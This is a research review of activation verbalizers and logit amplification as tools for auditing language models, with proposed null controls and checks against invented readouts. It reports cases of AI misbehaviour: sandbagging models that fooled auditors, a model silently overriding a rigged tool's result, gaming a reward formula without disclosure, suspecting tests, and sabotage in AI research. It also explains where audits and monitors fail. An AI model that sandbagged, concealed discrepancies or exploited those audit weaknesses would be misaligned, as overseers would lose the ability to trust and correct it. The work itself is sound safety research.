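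### When the verbalizer supplies its own knowledge

A verbal readout's claim can also be true of the text, and even of the world, without coming from the activation. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information "privileged" if one can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations at all token positions.

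They began with an existing benchmark of questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, without any activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64%, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes scored 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input.

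Li and colleagues then trained a separate network to recover the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the recovered text also averaged 64%. LIT could therefore have reached its score by working out what the input said and answering from its own knowledge, though the benchmark can't show whether it did.

To separate them, the researchers needed facts that only the target had learned. They invented 72 people, each with a country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. In one version, the facts fitted the names. In a second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they made up the names, countries and hobbies as well. The verbalizer then read activations from the sentence "My name is [person's name]". The table shows how often each method gave the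 country that the target had learned.

| Example of what the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Mohammad Aziz is from France | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, Li and colleagues scored the same LIT answers against the original, unshuffled countries, and 94% were correct. The verbalizer had evidently decoded the name from the activation and output the country it associated with that name. The score was higher than the 72% on the target that had learned those countries, so LIT didn't need the target's knowledge. This is stereotyping without any amplification, and anyone who tested only people with typical facts would mistake it for an excellent readout.

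The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because the target may not have retrieved the invented countries while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna", even though it could recall 86% of them when asked directly. In a larger set with at most ten possible countries, a probe identified the country from the activation for only 18% of new people, and guessing would get at least 10%. The verbalizers may therefore have missed facts that were barely present. The 94% are still errors, because in those cases LIT gave a definite answer that contradicted what the target had learned.

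Li and colleagues also reversed the gap in knowledge by training the verbalizer on the invented world and having it read activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on that world. A faithful readout would have scored zero. Across the six kinds of fact, LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had learned the invented facts too, the averages were 24% and 35%. The two tests may not have used exactly the same invented people, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge improved the answers.

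The scoring also inflated Patchscopes' results. Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer, and the researchers counted it as correct if any of those answers contained the right game. On the shuffled facts, it named the favourite board game 27% of the time, while an ordinary model with no activations scored 19% with the same number of attempts. Some of the apparent success must therefore come from repeated guesses among a few popular games.

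Adding a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "the official currency must be" followed by the wrong currency, also lowered LIT's accuracy considerably. Natural language autoencoders are not asked a specific question, so they avoid this cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the autoencoders' unprompted claims therefore deserve more weight. But even without a question, a verbalizer can add details that usually go with a name or topic.

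Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, and there is some evidence that these do convey more than the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings, Qwen was more accurate when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text. This differs from the currency test, where a text-only baseline matched LIT. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did better still from the text alone, so the descriptions revealed information that Qwen couldn't report but that a stronger model could get from the text.

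Results are less encouraging for predictions about behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which natural language autoencoders gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialize the verbalizer from the model under investigation, so it starts with whatever that model has learned. This creates a further ambiguity for audits, because a hidden objective in the verbalizer's output may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor could learn something about the model in either case, but only information from the activation would show that the objective was active at that token.

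### How a contrast would treat these errors

Subtracting a reference may cancel errors from the verbalizer's prior, meaning what it would write with little help from the activation. If it mentions a market stall for any vegetable, the stall is equally likely with and without the latent, so the ratio p/q is 1. But the result depends on the reference, as with the stereotype of green broccoli. Amplifying against an empty prompt would favour "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz, while a reference that contained his name could cancel the association.

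Details that the verbalizer fills in around a true theme are a harder problem, because they depend on content that is in the latent and missing from the reference. Suppose the verbalizer names a city in its description, although the latent contains no city. With made-up numbers, "Palermo" might have a probability of 1% for plain broccoli and 4% for purple broccoli, because the verbalizer associates purple broccoli with Sicily. If every other city's probability falls in the same proportion, amplification at α = 2 raises "Palermo" from 4% to about 41%. The subtraction thus amplifies the invented city along with the purple, and a plausibility constraint will not remove the city if no other city is much more likely.

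## Does amplification make a verbal readout more faithful?

The purple broccoli latent comes from the closest published test of this question. Gong and colleagues took latents from prompts that mention an unusual attribute, read them with Patchscopes, and measured how often that attribute appeared in the answer with and without amplification. It appeared more often with amplification in nearly every comparison. It is much less clear that this happened because the latents contain the attribute.

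### The test

Gong and colleagues started with 1,146 nouns, mostly everyday objects, and found the two colours that appear most often with each noun in a large collection of text. For broccoli these are green and purple. They asked each of four small language models which of the two colours the noun has, once with each colour listed first. They called a noun biased for a model if the model chose the more common colour both times. Each model had between 166 and 516 biased nouns. Three smaller tasks covered gender, culture (birthplace or religion) and age, such as whether someone with a given occupation is young or old.

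The source prompt always gives the less common attribute. The readout uses the activation from a single layer, chosen separately for each model. This is stricter than the scoring used by Li and colleagues, who accepted a correct answer from any layer.

BALOR then amplifies this readout against the plain-word reference, either adding each chosen token to both prompts (shared mode) or letting the reference continue with its own tokens (divided mode). Some questions offer both colours. In the open questions, the model sees several examples, each pairing a different noun with its less common colour, and then completes "the color of x is".

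The table gives the show rates for colour, with BALOR in shared mode.

| Model | Biased nouns | Two options: plain | Two options: BALOR | Open: plain | Open: BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 166 | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama3.2-1b | 344 | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama3-8b | 483 | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4b | 516 | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

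BALOR also improved results on most of the other tasks. On Llama3-8b, for instance, it raised the show rate from 0% to 54% on two-option gender questions and from 10% to 40% on culture questions. It usually beat fine-tuning, a steering method and three prompts that told the model to ignore outside knowledge.

But on open gender questions, the prompt telling the model to use only evidence from the input had a higher show rate than BALOR in shared mode, by 82% to 38% on Llama2-7b and 34% to 29% on Llama3-8b. On two-option age questions, divided mode scored higher than shared mode for three models, by as much as 92% to 50% on Llama3.2-1b. On colour questions, however, the same model scored 49% in divided mode and 72% in shared mode. Some of these differences are based on very few questions. The age task has only 45 occupations, and the gender scores for Llama3.2-1b move in steps of about 3.3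 points, as they would with 30 questions.

Gong and colleagues also varied α from 0.4 to 4.0 (w = 1.4 to 5) on the colour task. The shared mode beat the plain readout at every value on all four models, with peak gains of 12 to 33 percentage points. The divided mode was less steady and fell below the plain readout at some values, including α = 2.8 on Llama2-7b. The peak gains match the two-option gains in the table, so the table may show each model at whichever α scored best on the test questions.

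Patchscopes is also a weak method to start from. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers the activation at the last token of a short text and scored their answers to questions about the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.027 out of 1, and trained verbalizers scored between 0.42 and 0.61. BALOR's gains may therefore not carry over to verbalizers that already read activations well. The best trained verbalizer, Zhao and colleagues' own, improved without amplification, through training that rewarded correct content and accurate names and numbers. That training also raised the share of its outputs that were at least half repetition from under 1% to 28%.

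### A perfect score without reading the latent

In Gong and colleagues' colour test, the right answer is always the option that is less likely under the reference. They selected the biased nouns with almost the same question that serves as the reference, which ensures that the reference answer is "green". A program that ignored the latent and always gave the opposite of the reference answer would have a show rate of 100%.

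BALOR's shared mode scored between 40% and 78% on two-option questions across the four tasks, so it doesn't simply follow that rule. But amplification does push towards it. Under the log-odds rule, amplification moves the answer towards purple whenever the patched prompt favours green less strongly than the reference does. A purple latent would have this effect, but so would a patch that contains no colour and only makes the model's answer less certain. The table below shows the probability of "purple" in a made-up example where the reference gives green 90% and purple 10%.

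| Latent | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple broccoli | 45% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| No colour | 40% | 80% | 96% | over 99% |
| Green broccoli | 20% | 36% | 56% | 87% |

Without amplification, the most likely answer is green for all three latents. At α = 2 it is purple for all three, including the green one. If a test used only the purple latents, the show rate would rise from 0% to 100%. Raising α further can never lower that rate in this example, so a sweep over α would not reveal that amplification had begun to invent colours.

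The way the researchers chose the nouns makes this more likely. They kept the nouns for which one version of the question produced a firm "green". Because this selection favoured extreme cases, a different version will on average produce a less firm "green". Inserting a latent changes the question, so it could weaken the preference for green even if the latent added nothing.

This explanation fits the two-option scores better on some models than on others. Because each question appears with the options in both orders, a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. On Llama3-8b, the show rate rises by 33 points. The first 27 bring it up to 50%, and losing the preference for the common colour would be enough to explain them. On Llama2-7b, the rate never reaches 50%. On the other two models, BALOR ends more than 20 points above 50%, so the readout must favour the less common colour,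 either because the latent contains that colour or because amplification has overshot.

The open questions are better evidence. Rejecting green leaves many possible colours, yet BALOR named the right one 48% to 70% of the time, which would be hard without some colour information from the latents. Two features of the test still inflate the score. Every example in the prompt pairs a noun with its less common colour, which may teach the model to skip the obvious answer. The reference contains the same examples, so it should cancel some of this effect. The right answer is also always the noun's second most common colour, which makes it a likely guess once the most common one is ruled out.

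Gong and colleagues report BALOR's results only for biased nouns with the less common attribute. Their appendices contain no amplified readouts of latents from prompts about green broccoli, prompts that mention no colour, or prompts about a different object. They did run plain Patchscopes on the 630 to 980 nouns per model that were not biased. Running BALOR on those nouns would be an easy next step, because the reference usually does not strongly favour one attribute for BALOR to reject.

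### Amplifying the latent itself

Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, multiply the latent before inserting it, and compare this to classifier-free guidance. They mostly study the output of a layer's MLP, a block of the network that adds its output to the residual stream, so the output is the difference between the activation before the block and after it. They multiply this output by up to 15 and insert it without adding it back to the earlier activation. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the readout was "Chemical Compound" at a multiplier of 3, "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12.

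These answers get more specific and more accurate as the scale rises. But once the latent contains enough to identify the band, the model can supply California from its training, as a trained verbalizer did with the countries of people whose names it recognised. In another example, the plain readout of "Live" in "Saturday Night Live" was nonsense. A multiplier of 15 gave "A live television variety show", though someone could have guessed part of that from the word "Live" alone.

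Jacobi and Niv try at least six multipliers and choose the best one by its similarity to the expected meaning. That gives the amplified readout several chances to succeed and the plain readout only one. If an unrelated readout had a 5% chance of passing the similarity threshold, at least one of six independent readouts would have a 26% chance of passing. Jacobi and Niv report no null control, such as amplified latents from meaningless phrases, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the extra chances.

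They also multiply whole activations. An early activation for "Alexander the Great" was read out as "Barack Obama: 44th President", and tripling it changed the readout to "Ancient Greek king". Tripling doesn't change an activation's direction, and each layer rescales its input before using it, so the next layer receives the same input as before. But what the layers add is only a third as large relative to the activation, so more of the activation remains as it passes through the target prompt. This could make the readout more faithful without any contrast.

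Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found something similar. Injecting activations more strongly into an activation oracle barely changed its overall performance but raised its score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. They suggest that one token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, so a stronger injection helps overcome the model's habits.

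This is the most direct sign that a larger scale can reduce invention, but it is limited evidence about amplified contrasts because Bauer and colleagues scaled the whole activation and subtracted nothing. They also trained a new oracle for each version of their recipe, so the oracle had apparently learned to read the stronger input. An auditor who increases the scale for an already trained oracle may not get the same benefit. The score also depends on how specific the answers are. The new training data at first led the oracle to invent more, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to its making more specific claims.

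### A contrast with a null control

BALOR subtracts logits, but one can also subtract activations and give the difference to a verbalizer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether natural language autoencoders respond sensibly to such arithmetic. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the description named the expected word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. It almost never mentioned the subtracted word, so subtraction works as intended on this kind of readout.

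They then used 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four models. Each version was trained to play a guessing game and hide its own secret word. They gave the verbalizer the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on ordinary requests that didn't mention the game. For most versions, the verbalizer's output included the secret word at some token positions.

As a null control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often each version's readouts named the other versions' secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the readouts for versions with a different secret. "Song" was also common, but most other wrong words were rare. Without this control, the high success rate for the version hiding "book" would have looked like the method's best result.

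The control also helped test whether extra training improved the verbalizer. After this training, which used activation differences, the Qwen verbalizer named the right word in 36% of readouts for versions it had not trained on, up from 9%. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2% of readouts, so it had not simply learned to guess more, although "snow" appeared in up to 13% of readouts for one version hiding a different word. With a smaller reward for naming the word, the verbalizer instead learned to mention hints and secrets in almost every readout, whatever the input. Those descriptions all counted as correct because every version in the test was hiding a word.

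"Book" survived the subtraction because it came from the verbalizer. Subtracting activations changes only the verbalizer's input, so it can't cancel the verbalizer's biases. Subtracting logits can cancel them, but only if they affect both prompts equally. The problem also affected an audit of three models fine-tuned on harmful advice. The descriptions usually opened by naming a genre, such as a blog article, and the auditing agent treated these recurring labels as the main finding. Its reports averaged 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the Activation Difference Lens and 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models.

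Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't vary the scale of the difference, and their rescaling would cancel any multiplier applied to the difference alone. To test different scales, one could add w times the difference to the reference activation before rescaling. At w = 1 the sum is the fine-tuned model's own activation, and as w grows the sum's direction approaches that of the difference. Their readouts correspond to the limit of infinitely large w, and values between 1 and that limit remain untested.

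### Confident readouts of artificial vectors

Amplifying a contrast by a large factor can produce vectors unlike any the model computes on ordinary text. A verbalizer can still be confident about such vectors. *Dreaming Vectors*, a blog post about activation oracles, describes an extreme test in which the experimenter made vectors without using any text. The experimenter started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until an oracle for Gemma 2 9B gave a chosen answer a probability above 99%.

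Steering with some of the vectors had the effect that the oracle's answer implied. For one vector, the oracle answered "Bird" when asked which group of animals the model was thinking about. When the experimenter steered Gemma with that vector and asked for five animals, Gemma listed five birds. Without steering, it listed elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger and penguin.

In a second search, the experimenter looked for a vector that would make the oracle answer "Bird" while changing Gemma's final activations on neutral prompts as little as possible. With the resulting vector, the oracle again gave "Bird" over 99% confidence. When steered with this vector at strengths of 300 and 500, Gemma listed dogs, cats and elephants. At 1,000, it began repeating itself but still named no birds. The experimenter ran the bird test three times and got the same pattern each time.

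So a readout can be confident even when the activation is unnatural or doesn't affect the model in the way the readout suggests. The oracle also accepted very different directions for the same concept. For most concepts, the vectors from the search had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with ordinary steering vectors that the oracle also accepted. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one model, only about 40% of steering attempts showed a clear effect, and the bird vector is the only reliable case of a convincing vector without the suggested effect. The search was also designed to find failures, unlike amplification of an ordinary difference, so the experiment shows that such vectors exist but not how often an auditor would meet one.

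Other measures of confidence might not catch the problem either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found, in tests on models with hidden words, that an oracle's stated confidence was useless, while agreement among twenty sampled answers was well calibrated for free-text answers. The answer for the artificial bird vector would pass this agreement check, because an answer with a probability above 99% appears in all twenty samples at least 82% of the time. Natural activations can also produce confident errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an oracle that was asked about a request to bypass electronic locks and invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

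### An experiment that would measure invention

None of these studies combines a sweep of the scale with a null control, so the direct evidence that amplification makes verbal readouts more faithful is thin. The missing experiment would be a small extension of BALOR. It would keep the question "green or purple?" and the plain broccoli reference, and change only the latent:

| Source of the latent | Faithful readout | Readout that only rejects the reference |
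|---|---|---|
| "Here is a purple broccoli" | purple | purple |
| "Here is a green broccoli" | green | purple |
| "Here is a broccoli" | green, as in the reference | purple |
| "Here is a white car" | no preference | purple |
| Random vector of the same length | no preference | purple |

If only the readouts of the purple latents shift towards "purple" as α rises, amplification is bringing out content in those latents. If the readouts of the plain broccoli latents shift too, at least part of the gain comes from pushing readouts away from the reference. If the readouts of the green latents shift, amplification is overturning correct readouts. If the readouts of random vectors shift but those of plain broccoli don't, that suggests unnatural inputs are the problem.

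The useful measure is the gap between how often purple latents give "purple" answers and how often each control does. Llama3-8b's show rate of 56% would be weak evidence if plain broccoli latents also gave "purple" 50% of the time, but strong evidence if they gave it 10% of the time. The best α is the one with the widest gap, and it may be well below the α with the highest show rate. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points with Llama3-8b's 483 biased nouns, but it could easily produce a 30-point gap with 15 nouns, so the smallest gender and age sets couldn't give a reliable answer.

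An open-ended question about the colour of orange broccoli would add another check. If the amplified readout is "purple", it reflects that the colour is unusual but replaces orange with the most likely unusual colour. This would be stereotyping towards the second most common version of a concept.

To measure invention in longer text, the experimenter could ask for a description of x at several scales and count the details that the source prompt doesn't support, such as places and sizes. If amplification is faithful, "purple" should become more common for the purple latents while unsupported details stay as rare as they were at w = 1. Testing random vectors wouldn't reveal every invention, because if the verbalizer links purple broccoli with Palermo, it will mention the city only when the latent is purple. To catch such inventions, the experimenter has to compare each claim with the source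 prompt and then check whether the latent itself encodes a place, for example with a probe trained to detect one.

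## How can an auditor tell a finding from an artefact of amplification?

Controlled experiments can show how often a type of readout invents content, but an auditor has to judge one readout of one model, usually without knowing the right answer. Suppose a travel company has fine-tuned a chatbot, and amplified readouts of it keep naming one airline. The auditor may report that the company trained the chatbot to favour that airline, even though the name came from the verbalizer or the reference. Or, if the name appears among broken sentences, the auditor may blame the amplification and approve a chatbot that does favour the airline.

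*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that produced both false alarms and a miss, though without amplification. One team prepared three harmless models and two that were sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on tests than they could). A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models. It gave Cedar, a real sandbagger, a probability of 25% and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

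The first team had trained odd but harmless habits into some of the models, such as using double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. These habits made the auditors suspicious and caused false alarms in the probes. Amplified text also has many oddities, so an auditor who treats strangeness as evidence could easily make the same mistake.

### Five checks

Null controls and a sweep of the scale only repeat the readout with different inputs or settings. A new reference or a benign model may require training another model, and confirmation may require access to the training data. It therefore makes sense to run the checks in this order:

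| Check | Sign of an artefact | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Run null controls | The content appears for inputs that lack it | Accusing a model of something the readout adds to any input |
| Report the whole sweep, including w = 1 | The content appears at only one chosen setting | Exaggerating a weak trait, or dismissing one that is readable at a lower scale |
| Change the reference | The content disappears or reverses | Blaming the model for a property of the reference |
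| Repeat on a benign model | The audit finds the trait there too | Accusing a model because the audit finds something in every model |
| Confirm without amplification | Ordinary behaviour, activations and training data show no trace of it | Reporting what only the amplified model does, or dismissing a real trait that looks like nonsense |

### Null controls

For the travel chatbot, the auditor could run the same readout on other fine-tunes of the same base model. If the airline appears there too, it probably came from the readout. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used this control and found that their verbalizer often output "book" regardless of which word a model was hiding.

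Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, builds a null control into the score itself. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account, then changed one or two details to produce fluent but false rivals. Another language model acted as judge and tried to pick out the true account from an autoencoder's description of an activation. Denamganaï also measured how well the judge did with descriptions shuffled among the conversations, and used this score as the floor:

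gain = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

The floor can be above chance because a true account may sound more natural than an edited one. For example, if a judge scores 70% with the right descriptions and 66% with shuffled ones, the gain is only 12%, because the judge improved by 4 of the 34 points between the floor and a perfect score.

That was also the gain for Qwen2.5-7B. It was about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, and between 92% and 100% when the judge read the conversation instead. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they conveyed the topic but few of the details. This suggests that an auditor can trust a readout that the chatbot has learned something about airlines far more than a readout about a particular airline.

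### The whole sweep

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, amplified the logit differences of models trained on false facts, at six strengths from w = 1 to w = 11. They generated each sample from a minimal prompt, such as "The", without chat formatting. One language model summarised the samples, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5 for the specific facts it recovered.

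Without amplification (w = 1), the average grade was 3.71 for Gemma-3-1B but only 1.82 for Qwen3-32B. At w = 3 and without the plausibility constraint, Qwen3-32B reached 4.36. Much of the content was available in the smaller model without amplification, while amplification seems to have mattered much more in the larger one. Part of the larger model's improvement may come from dropping the constraint, because the constraint can discard faint content.

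If the travel chatbot names the airline in 2% of ordinary replies, and this share rises steadily with w while the null controls stay flat, amplification is exaggerating something real. If the name first appears at the last scale before the text breaks down, the sweep offers little support for the finding. If the text is garbled at w = 5 but readable at w = 2, the auditor should read the text at w = 2 before dismissing the finding.

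### A different reference and a benign model

A misleading comparison can make a harmless model look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues let their auditors compare each model with a small one known to be harmless. The small model scored 97% at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, which was surprisingly good compared with some larger models. An honest larger model could therefore look as if it was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. This may partly explain why the auditors put the chance of sandbagging at this game at 80% for one harmless model and 90% for another.

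For the travel chatbot, subtracting the base model leaves everything the chatbot learned about travel. Subtracting another company's travel chatbot should leave less of what the two chatbots share, and the airline should still stand out if only this company's chatbot favours it. An auditor could also take one readout using the model's base model as the reference and another using a model with a safety prompt, then compare the two. Both references worked in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. A finding that disappears when the reference changes isn't necessarily false, because the new reference may have the same trait, in which case subtracting it removes the trait from the readout.

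Auditing a benign model tests the whole process, including the search for a good scale and the person or agent who interprets the text. The benign model should have similar training and some harmless quirks of its own, and the auditor should investigate it with the same instructions and the same suspicion. In Taylor and colleagues' game, for example, training on one correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also raised some harmless models' scores, so an improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

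False alarms matter most when the trait is rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people looked for sabotage in records of research done by AI. If 1% of such records contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the ones they flagged would contain it, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The auditing agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But if only 1% of fine-tunes were harmful, about 64% of the ones it flagged would be harmless.

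The same experiments show that a detection rate measured at a single false-alarm rate can be misleading. Giving one version of the agent a tool for summarising training data hardly changed its detection rate at 5% false alarms (57.6% without the tool and 59.5% with it), but at 1% false alarms the rate fell from 47.7% to 4.2%.

### Confirmation without amplification

To check whether the chatbot favours an airline, the auditor can give it the same travel request with the airlines' names swapped and compare its ordinary replies. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates such experiments with an agent. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. Thirty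 replies are too few to detect a habit that appears once in ten thousand, but the auditor can still compute the probability that the unamplified model gives to the suspicious text.

Training data can show that a detail that looks invented is a real finding. In Brzozowski and colleagues' readouts, a Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing, variously as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug-approval committee and an expert on Roman concrete. She doesn't exist, but the training documents mentioned her because the language model that wrote them had reused the same fictional expert. Without those documents, an auditor might have dismissed her as confabulation.

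The content was real in all five sets of documents. In four of them, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents, and the readouts mentioned her at 0.3 to 1.0 times that rate. In the cake-baking set, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the readouts, about a hundred times as often.

### Two findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The most detailed published examples of confirming what a readout shows come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The audit used readouts of ordinary activations without amplification, but the same steps would apply to an amplified readout.

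Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned drinking vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the coming reply and almost never named other foreign languages. This comparison is a null control that rules out a verbalizer that mentions foreign languages at random.

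The apparent fixation on the user's native language suggested that someone might have translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The investigators later found training data of this kind, which strongly supports the explanation because the data exist independently of any readout. An even stronger test would be to train without the faulty data and see whether the switching stops. Even then, the result would explain the behaviour without proving that the model held a belief about the user.

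In the other case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 rather than the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

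The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The investigators took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. In another test, described in the model's system card, Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" This is weak evidence, because users might ask the same after a correct answer. Repeating the test on a conversation where the tool did return 491 would show whether the doubt was specific to the false report. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but the evidence that the model saw its answer as deceptive is much weaker.

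### Editing an explanation to see what changes

An auditor can also test a description by editing it and steering the model with the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in the couplet experiment by changing "rabbit" to "mouse". The rhyme changed about half the time, and some of the new lines were awkward. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on a smaller Claude model at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

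The edited text contained the word "mouse", so steering might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. The share of odd answers rose more than with random vectors, and every answer was still a number.

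This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit didn't introduce odd numbers. But Šekrst and Geld point out that adding the vector may work like telling the model that even numbers are penalised. The model would respond to that whether or not the original activation contained a belief about rewards. Random vectors are also a weak control. A stronger one would use an edit of similar size to an unrelated part of the description. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

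### Does the model suspect a test?

Training data can't show whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readouts changed when that suspicion should change. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model grade the description of each one. They flagged a transcript if the grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

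This rule flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 sets of real tests, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. When the experimenters rewrote the prompts for 11 tests to make them more realistic, the flagged share stayed the same or fell in every case, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

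The experimenters then steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and the flagged share moved in the expected direction on all six tests. This result is less informative than it seems, because the verbalizer read activations to which the experimenters had added a "testing" direction, and it may just have reported what they put in. Šekrst and Geld object more broadly that an activation encoding only the artificial style of the prompts could produce the same results. Prompts that look artificial but clearly aren't tests, such as a student's pasted homework question, would help separate this explanation from awareness of testing.

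The rule for flagging transcripts also needs care, because 50 tokens give 50 chances for a false alarm. Suppose that the grader wrongly flags each token with probability f, and that these errors are independent. The chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is then

1 − (1 − f)^50

| False alarms per token | Any of 50 tokens | Any of 200 tokens | At least 2 of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 0.1% |
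| 1% | 39% | 87% | 9% |

If amplification raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% per token, a spot check of single tokens might not reveal the change, but the share of wrongly flagged transcripts would rise from 5% to 39%. Requiring two flagged tokens instead of one would reduce false alarms in this example, but it would miss more transcripts in which the suspicion is brief. The one-token rule already missed some in a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the rule flagged, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

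The grader's errors are probably not independent across tokens, since a conversation about software testing could mislead it at many of them. The auditor therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole transcripts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. However, their 2 false alarms in 50 coding transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test with 6% of its transcripts flagged is hard to distinguish from this baseline. They recommend using the share of transcripts flagged only to compare conditions, because a share of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

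### Are readouts only a source of hypotheses?

People often defend unreliable readouts by saying they only need to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this approach, and it worked for the language switching. It also worked on a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, where auditing agents with an autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing the training data.

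Whether the defence holds depends partly on how much money or time each test takes. If one lead in 50 is real, each finding costs about $100 when a test costs $2, and takes about a year when a test takes a researcher a week. The readout should also suggest better leads than cheaper methods do. In Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench tests, the most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, activation oracles and autoencoders gave an agent no advantage over the transcript, and some of their readouts misled it.

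The defence fails if no independent test exists. Bazzani and Mossing report an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 in which descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to verify hypotheses is most sound in the cases where auditors least need it. Ordinary behaviour is easy to test, but the readouts are supposed to reveal hidden goals and private suspicions, and outside of models with planted goals there is usually no known answer to compare them with.

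A test may also be less independent than it looks. Steering with an edited description relies on the reconstructor, which was trained alongside the verbalizer on the same text. A freshly trained probe, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* treats as a separate way to read the activation, was not part of that training. Kocher and colleagues' token lists can similarly help check amplified text, because they involve no amplified sampling.

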